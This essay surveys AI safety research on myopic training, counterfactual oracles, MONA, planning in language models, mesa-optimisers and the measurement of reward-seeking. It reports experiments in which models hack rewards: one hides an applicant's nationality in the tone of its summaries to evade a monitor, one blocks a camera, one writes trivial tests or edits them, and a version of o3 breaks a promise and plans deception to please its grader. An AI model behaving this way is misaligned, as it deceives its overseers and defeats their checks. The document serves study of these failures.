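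This happened most with large populations and short intervals. A population of 1,000 is more likely than a population of 10 to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

A test with predictions gave a similar result. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if its second guess was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero on the next step. Guessing that high added at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduced the error later. Ordinary learners kept guessing close to zero, while large populations with an outer loop often learned to guess above 0.5.

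### How the future gets back in

One explanation is that the outer loop scores learners over a longer period than they optimize for. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted each agent to increase its total reward over an interval. The agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A company could do the same by accident if it trained a recommender on single clicks and then kept whichever version got the most clicks over three months.

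But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learners' own. This happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so its present reward includes the benefit of its earlier cooperation.

Suppose a population always cooperates until one learner switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 on that step, and the outer loop copies it. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first step. After that, the defectors earn −1/2 per step while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing the defectors. The outer loop comes to favour agents that invest in the future, although it compares only present rewards.

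Judging each copy of the warehouse program on its profit for the day may therefore not be enough to stop the program from planning ahead. It removes the longer time-scale, but a copy that planned well yesterday will still earn more today. The owner would also have to make sure that no copy benefits from its own earlier decisions.

The correlation can even mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's average reward and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. They again set $\gamma$ to 0 and had the agent act at random a tenth of the time.

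If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating an average of −1/2, so the agent would correctly prefer to defect. But the agent tends to repeat itself. During a run of cooperation, most of its cooperative moves earn 0, and during a run of defection, most of its defections earn −1/2. These runs can bring the two averages closer together, so that the agent keeps returning to cooperation.

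In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed this way, and the failures persisted when the researchers ran the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. However, they had given the agent one invented memory of earning −1/2 by defecting, and always started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this preparation, the agent always learned to defect. So the Q-learning result shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

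None of these learners reasoned its way around its short-sightedness. The agent trained with an outer loop had only one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting, so it couldn't have represented a plan. This result supports Krueger's suspicion that selection can produce behaviour that an agent would never have chosen for itself. It also shows that a developer can't confirm that a system is myopic by checking only $\gamma$.

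### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call context swapping. They run several learners in separate copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ spends step $t$ in copy

$$j = (i + t) \bmod N$$

An agent that cooperates now still raises the next reward in that copy, but another agent will collect it. Cooperating therefore helps a competitor and gives the agent no advantage in the outer loop's selection.

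In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. Every Q-learning agent also passed. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, the type of user who sees it becomes more interested in similar articles. Users who like the top article also become more likely to return. The recommender learns to predict clicks and gets no reward for changing its audience.

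Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time and used population-based training to copy the most accurate ones every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than without this copying. But users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender was more than 60 percent accurate, and it caused less change below that level. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. A developer who tested only weak recommenders would have missed this effect.

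In the simulated news services, swapping didn't noticeably slow or reduce the changes caused by population-based training, and it made ordinary learning harder. In the game, every copy has the same rules and the same best strategy, so an agent can move between copies without relearning anything. The news services started out identical but drifted apart as each acquired its own audience, so a swapped recommender that had adapted to one audience had to serve another.

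The simulation is very crude, and its designers built the feedback into it. The results also depend on the mix of users changing faster than their interests do. But the reason swapping failed probably applies to real services, since their audiences differ and no company has 20 identical groups of customers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the value of later steps, but it doesn't prevent problems within a step. For example, a forecaster that makes a single prediction and cares only about its accuracy can still gain by making a self-fulfilling one.

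Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example with an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Someone asks it to predict the profit of a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction. Investors and customers react to what they read, so the company actually earns 70 percent of what it would have earned, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8. To be exactly right, the oracle has to predict 10.5:

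$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$$

The prediction comes true because the oracle made it. Higher profits may be welcome, but the same incentive to make predictions come true would be dangerous if someone asked about a war or a bank failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in wording its answer could choose the wording most likely to make the answer come true. People who ask about future risks want the opposite, a warning that leads them to prevent what it describes.

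Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle a reward for accuracy.

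Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a number that equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle does best by giving the average value of $F$ when the answer is erased. For the company, that is 6. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

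This protection reduces accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error after erasures fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because publishing them raised every profit to 1.3 times the predicted figure. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if they happen one time in a hundred, it needs about a hundred questions to get each training example.

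The automatic process must also be able to check the answer and must be impossible to manipulate. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people would have to carry out the treatment even when they never saw the oracle's prediction. They also couldn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

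*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer. But like Scientist AI's counterfactual questions, this version still leaves out how people will react to the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such answers describe the wrong world, since the person asking intends to read them.

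The alternative is to ask for a prediction that will still be correct after people have read it. If $p$ is the published probability of an event, it should satisfy

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{people read } p) = p$$

But several values of $p$ may satisfy this. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90 percent chance if they panic, and they panic whenever the published probability is above 20 percent. Both 2 percent and 90 percent are then correct answers, and the oracle determines whether the bank is likely to fail by picking one. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* puts it, choosing among the solutions "is an act". An oracle that aims only for accuracy might pick whichever outcome it can predict more precisely.

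Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose its answers only from a short list of safe ones. This design depends on myopia. If the oracle cared about its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A five-bit answer has 32 possible values, but a pair of them has 1,024, and the developer may not have checked every combination.

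### Far-sighted approval

Myopia also makes a system less useful, since a lot of good work brings benefits only later. A programming agent that optimizes only for its present step has no reason to write careful tests for code it hasn't written yet.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of that usefulness. The group works at Google DeepMind and includes Rohin Shah. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

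$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

MONA is a training method designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A reward hack is behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted, and a multi-step hack needs at least two steps that work together. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards influence what the agent learned to do in earlier steps.

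In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

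In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with the same income and expenses. The monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

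In the last setting, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. In the results Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network, the agent did this 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

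With MONA, developers give up any effective strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still mostly detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

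MONA also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The developer therefore has to make each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

The method turned out to depend on the overseer not knowing the results. In a version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent soon learned to signal nationality in the summary again, because the copy responded to the summary's tone. Each step was still myopic, but the approval made its reward depend on the later outcome. The outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' experiments had caused a similar problem in a different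 way.

Good approval may also be hard to automate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with a simple learned one. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This was a small pilot whose best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath notes, an agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

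### Next-word predictors that plan ahead

Farquhar and colleagues add that myopic training removes one incentive for long strategies but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't follow one. How a system works inside can differ greatly from how it was trained. For example, developers first train language models to predict only the next word or word fragment, but the models still learn to prepare for words that come much later.

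*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only at the end of the line.

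A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for some concept. Lindsey and colleagues changed these features to check that they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led towards "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. It usually changed the rest of the line to fit.

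Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans, since it relies on a simplified substitute for the real model. But the experiments on the model itself are good evidence that it sometimes chooses the end of a line first and writes towards it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one company's model. They measured how a model's internal activity differed after lines with different rhymes, then added that difference at a single point near the end of the first line. In one example, this changed the model's continuation of "Soaring above" from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

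They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to finish what was left. It picked a word with the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues also found planning in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before it reached the noun. Planning was generally stronger in larger models and in those trained further to follow instructions.

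### Why training on the next word isn't fully myopic

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains how next-word training can produce planning. When a model processes a word, it stores internal results that it can reuse for later words. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error over the text, so an error on the twentieth word can change what the model learns to calculate at the fifth.

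A model might prepare for later words in two ways. It might calculate something that is useless for the present word but will help with later ones, which is called pre-caching. Or the calculations that help with the present word might also happen to help with later ones. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues blocked the route by which later errors influence earlier calculations and measured how much worse the model became, a difference they call the myopia gap.

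The gap between the ordinary and myopic models was very large on an artificial task. The model read a series of numbers and sometimes had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. A small model could do this easily only if it computed the function for each number as it arrived, before it was clear whether the result would be needed. In one version of the task, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic one. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

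With real text, small models such as GPT-2 did nearly as well under myopic training as under ordinary training, which suggests that they rely mostly on breadcrumbs rather than pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Removing the influence of later errors would therefore make training more myopic, but it would also reduce performance, by an amount that seems to grow with the size of the model.

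### Planning an answer and caring what happens next

A model that plans a rhyme doesn't necessarily have a goal beyond the poem, or even a goal for how the poem turns out. In next-word training, the text is already written, so the model's prediction for the fifth word doesn't change the sixth. Training can reward the model for calculations that help with later predictions, but not for choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict. If it could, a model might learn to write "the" repeatedly, because that text would be easy to predict.

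In Krueger and colleagues' game, by contrast, cooperating changes the reward the agent can get on the next step. That agent could act as if it cared about the future even if it were too simple to plan. A language model can plan a whole paragraph without having any incentive to affect what happens afterwards. To find out how myopic a system is, a developer therefore has to ask both how far ahead it calculates and which consequences can affect its training or selection.

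Later training can make a short-sighted model less short-sighted. An early reply can affect the user's next message, so when developers use reinforcement learning on whole conversations, a later reward can reinforce the early reply that helped produce it. Training each reply separately prevents this, but only if a reply's score doesn't depend on what the user does next.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on single replies, using ratings from reviewers who never see what happened afterwards. The model may plan a whole reply carefully, but its training doesn't reward it for making the customer return. If the company then keeps whichever versions of the model have the most returning customers, it may end up with one that leaves small problems unsolved so that people have to come back.

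## Does training produce goal-directed systems that nobody asked for?

A company's customer-service chatbot might leave small problems unsolved out of habit. Or training might have given it a goal, such as getting customers to return, and it might look for ways to reach that goal. The company would notice the difference when it tried to stop the behaviour. If it rewarded the chatbot for solving every problem, a habit should fade. A chatbot with the goal might solve every problem but find another way to bring customers back, such as advising them to check again the next day.

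### Why hard tasks might produce an internal search

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) that training can produce the second kind of chatbot without anyone intending it. They use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that searches through possible plans for one that scores well by some internal measure. Training is itself a search, so a mesa-optimiser is a search process produced by another search. Its internal measure may differ from the one the developers used in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who plan for many other things and use contraception.

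They expect an inner search mainly because it can be the simplest solution to a hard task. Suppose a robot has to get out of mazes with 20 junctions, where one turn at each junction is open and the other leads to a dead end. There are about a million such mazes, and a table of routes would need an entry for each. A routine that tries paths on a map and backs out of dead ends takes a few lines of code and works for all of them. If training favours simple solutions, it should find the routine before the table.

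Variety matters too. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ different environments. It puts $x$ into building a general search procedure and spreads the rest evenly over the environments as specific tuning. If $f(x)$ is how much the search procedure helps in each environment, training does best with the $x$ that maximises

$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x)$$

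Suppose $P$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $\sqrt{x}$. With one environment, training should put only 0.25 of the 100 into the search procedure. It should put in 25 with ten environments and all 100 with twenty or more, because a search procedure helps in every environment, while tuning for one environment helps only there.

However, a simple solution doesn't have to be a search. In any maze whose walls all connect, the robot can get out by keeping its left hand on the wall. This rule is shorter than the search routine and doesn't use the exit's location. Hubinger and colleagues also accept that a search takes time whenever the system runs, so training that penalises slow answers may favour stored responses.

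Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize a wider set of arguments in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). Their main target is the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, a system that behaves well only to gain power later, because far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than not. They reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't learn anything general. Suppose a network learns yes-or-no labels for 1,000 photographs and then has to label 100 new ones. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with the old labels, and most get about half the new photographs wrong. Real networks do much better because training doesn't pick at random from all the possibilities that fit the training data.

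Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place where it stores a goal. If it doesn't, we can't predict that training will install the simplest goal. Defenders of the simplicity argument answer that we should count programs, weighting shorter ones more heavily, instead of counting possible patterns of behaviour. With this weighting, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalise, and a short search routine keeps its advantage. But nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of what a large network has learned, so their reply leaves an internal search possible without showing that it is likely.

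A more direct argument is based on what training rewards. One commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL* reasons that reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens whatever thinking is good at achieving them. Another replies that this depends on the designer, who could give the reward only when the system reached a good outcome by acceptable means. Neither commenter's reasoning depends on counting goals, but the argument does require an account of how much faster training strengthens one kind of thinking than another.

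### How reward spreads a trait

*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post, offers a simple mathematical model of this. The model sorts every attempt at a task by whether the system is reward-seeking, meaning that it thinks about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusions. It then tracks how the share of each kind of attempt changes.

It helps to measure the shares in log-odds. If a trait appears in a share $p$ of attempts, its log-odds are

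$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a trait starts in 1 percent of attempts, which is a log-odds of about −4.6, and each unit of training adds 0.3.

| Units of training | Log-odds | Share of attempts with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 5 | −3.1 | 4% |
| 10 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 15 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 30 | 4.4 | 99% |

The trait appears in half of all attempts after about 15 units. A developer who checked after 5 units would find it in one attempt in 25 and might dismiss it. Making the trait ten times rarer at the start delays the halfway point by only about 8 units.

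The increase of 0.3 could come from a difference in reward. Suppose attempts in which the system thinks about the grader earn 0.8 on average, the others earn 0.5, and each unit of training adds the difference to the trait's log-odds. The trait spreads as long as the difference lasts. But the other attempts also improve with practice. If they catch up after 5 units, the trait stops spreading at about 4 percent of attempts, and the system ends up doing the task well, usually without thinking about reward.

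In the model, reward-seeking can therefore win in a single environment either by starting far enough ahead that the more specific skills don't catch up in time, or by starting level and improving faster. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes in words how a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the system could have acted on.

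Training on many environments can favor a general habit over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of training equally among its environments. A trick starts with a 1 percent success rate and gains 0.6 in log-odds per unit of training in its own environment. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at the same rate and gains only 0.3 per unit, but it gains from training in every environment. With one environment, the trick reaches a 50 percent success rate after about 8 units and the habit after about 15. With twenty environments, each trick receives only 5 units and ends at 17 percent, while the habit receives all 100 and works almost every time.

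The post finds the same tendency in simulations where the environments vary and the system carries over more of what it learns between similar ones. With enough variety, reward-seeking could dominate even if it was very rare at first. The lower its starting probability, the more variety was needed, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. These results assume that reward-seeking improves performance on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do.

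The model's result depends heavily on those assumptions. The model also treats reward-seeking as all or nothing and assumes that ordinary practice on a task doesn't improve a reward-seeker's performance on it. Its creator warns against taking the details seriously. A reader adds that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training may simply favour useful general skills. *Geodesic's Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises the traits an AI has before reinforcement learning begins, since training may mostly amplify what is already common.

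Even if varied training favours a general motivation, that motivation might not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that all score as well as possible in training, and that it has no special advantage over the rest. Redwood Research also thinks it far from certain that any of them will arise, because developers can use training methods that let well-meaning motivations score almost as highly.

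### Trait Selection Decomposition

A toy model needs measurements from real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report that it worked across several training pipelines and models.

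Separating the pressures matters because the same increase in a behavior can need different remedies depending on its cause. Suppose a model starts mentioning graders in its answers to mathematics problems. If this earns it more reward on mathematics, the developer should change how the mathematics is graded. But if the habit earned reward in programming and carried over, changing the mathematics grader will do little good. A developer who tracks only how often the model mentions graders can't tell which of these happened.

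The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' formula and with the March toy model. Developers often add variety to stop a system from learning tricks that work in only one setting, but this may replace those tricks with a general habit of looking for tricks.

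### A test for reward-seeking

Reward-seekers are hard to identify because a system whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is to help its users behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of one. A language model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it avoids cheating only because a grader might notice.

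In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two motives. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They first had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and some other authority prefers the opposite. They then trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no described behavior to imitate. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

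The opposing preferences are essential. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority at a time, and models assumed that the others agreed with it. A model might then use the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users wanted it too. This explanation fails when the documents say that users want the opposite.

Let $p$ be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking as the difference in log-odds:

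$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

Telling a model in its instructions what the grader wants may not work, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward this answer.

To check their method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three longer tests, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader, perhaps because that model's training was the least successful.

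Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They varied three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and used 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, the model's choice changed much less over training. This counts against the idea that later versions had simply become better at remembering the documents, because better memory should have strengthened their response to every authority.

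In one test of honesty, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
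|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, and the documents in favour of finishing the task barely changed that. The other documents made this dishonest model behave honestly by persuading it that honesty would be to its advantage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, also showed a much larger gap for the late version.

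The motive was sometimes explicit in the written reasoning. In one case, the late version's reasoning noted that the leadership treated any broken promise as a serious failure, concluded that the grader would run tests only a finished program could pass, and laid out a plan for the deception. But the motive doesn't always appear in writing. On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

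Reward hacking and reward-seeking also seem to occur together. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing the tests for its code. On one style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. Another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 2 points before such training and 15 after. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

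These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model act on its beliefs about reward. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to write documents that reliably changed a model's behaviour. The documents may have failed to change what Olmo believed about its grader,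 or Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking. If Olmo's training didn't encourage it, reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, and comparing the two training runs could show developers how to avoid it.

### Training can spread good traits too

If reward can make a model care about its grader in many settings, it might also make a model honest in many settings. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. They mixed a small number of them into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of training without them.

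The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Jagadeesh and colleagues then used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. When they instead left out health and science, it improved on tests of medical advice.

The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Instructions to play a harmful character had less effect on it, although it responded to helpful instructions as well as the comparison model did. When researchers trained it to give bad medical advice, its behavior also worsened less, especially on tests outside medicine. That last comparison is less informative because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have produced the difference.

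In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) independently reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Most of Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a model that has learned to be honest from one that has learned that graders reward honesty, because both would score well. In the other OpenAI study, the late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9 percent of attempts when it believed that honesty would earn reward, and a tester who saw only those attempts would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by convincing the model with beneficial training that its grader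 rewards finishing tasks by any means, then asking it to keep a promise.

### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Convergent rationality would be easier to believe if models became more consistent as they became more capable. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported something like this in "Utility Engineering" (2025). They asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a sum of money or seeing a policy adopted. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

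Their method treats the utility of each outcome as slightly random, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that the model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

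More capable models fitted this description better. They also had fewer circular preferences of the kind that the program that traded fruit had. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. When asked open-ended questions, those models usually picked the outcome that the method had given the highest utility.

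Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people in some countries far more than the lives of people in others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as the models get larger, and that developers should study and control these values directly.

Critics question whether the answers reflect values at all. "Randomness, Not Representation" (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly change the preferences a model appears to have. The paper also criticises the forced choice between two outcomes, because a model that regards two lives as equal can't give that answer. The forced choice also creates a problem for the coherence debate in decision theory. Thornley's main example of harmless incoherence is an agent that can't rank two things, and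 a test that always requires a ranking won't detect such an agent.

Stated preferences may also have little to do with what a model does during a task. A model can learn from human writing that most people prefer $100 to $10, and that health is better than illness, without pursuing money or health. A model that learned human writing better would give more consistent answers, so the trend Mazeika and colleagues found could appear even if no model had any goals.

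### Do more capable models make more consistent mistakes?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in a different way and reached a more doubtful conclusion. They asked whether models fail like someone who pursues the wrong goal or like someone who is just disorganised. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

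The bias term measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. The variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model's error-incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if it has no consistent tendency towards any wrong answer.

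This share can rise even when a model improves in every way. Suppose a developer replaces a small model with a larger one.

| | Bias term | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The large model makes fewer consistent mistakes and fewer random ones. Its error-incoherence more than doubles because the consistent mistakes fell faster.

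Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still much less consistent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

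The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

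Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their reasons is that a language model doesn't start as an optimiser and has to be trained to act like one. They add that only a tiny fraction of the systems that could produce a series of actions consistently optimise a single goal. This is another counting argument, and Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it too. Only a tiny fraction of the systems that could produce a series of letters write grammatical English, but training produces them easily.

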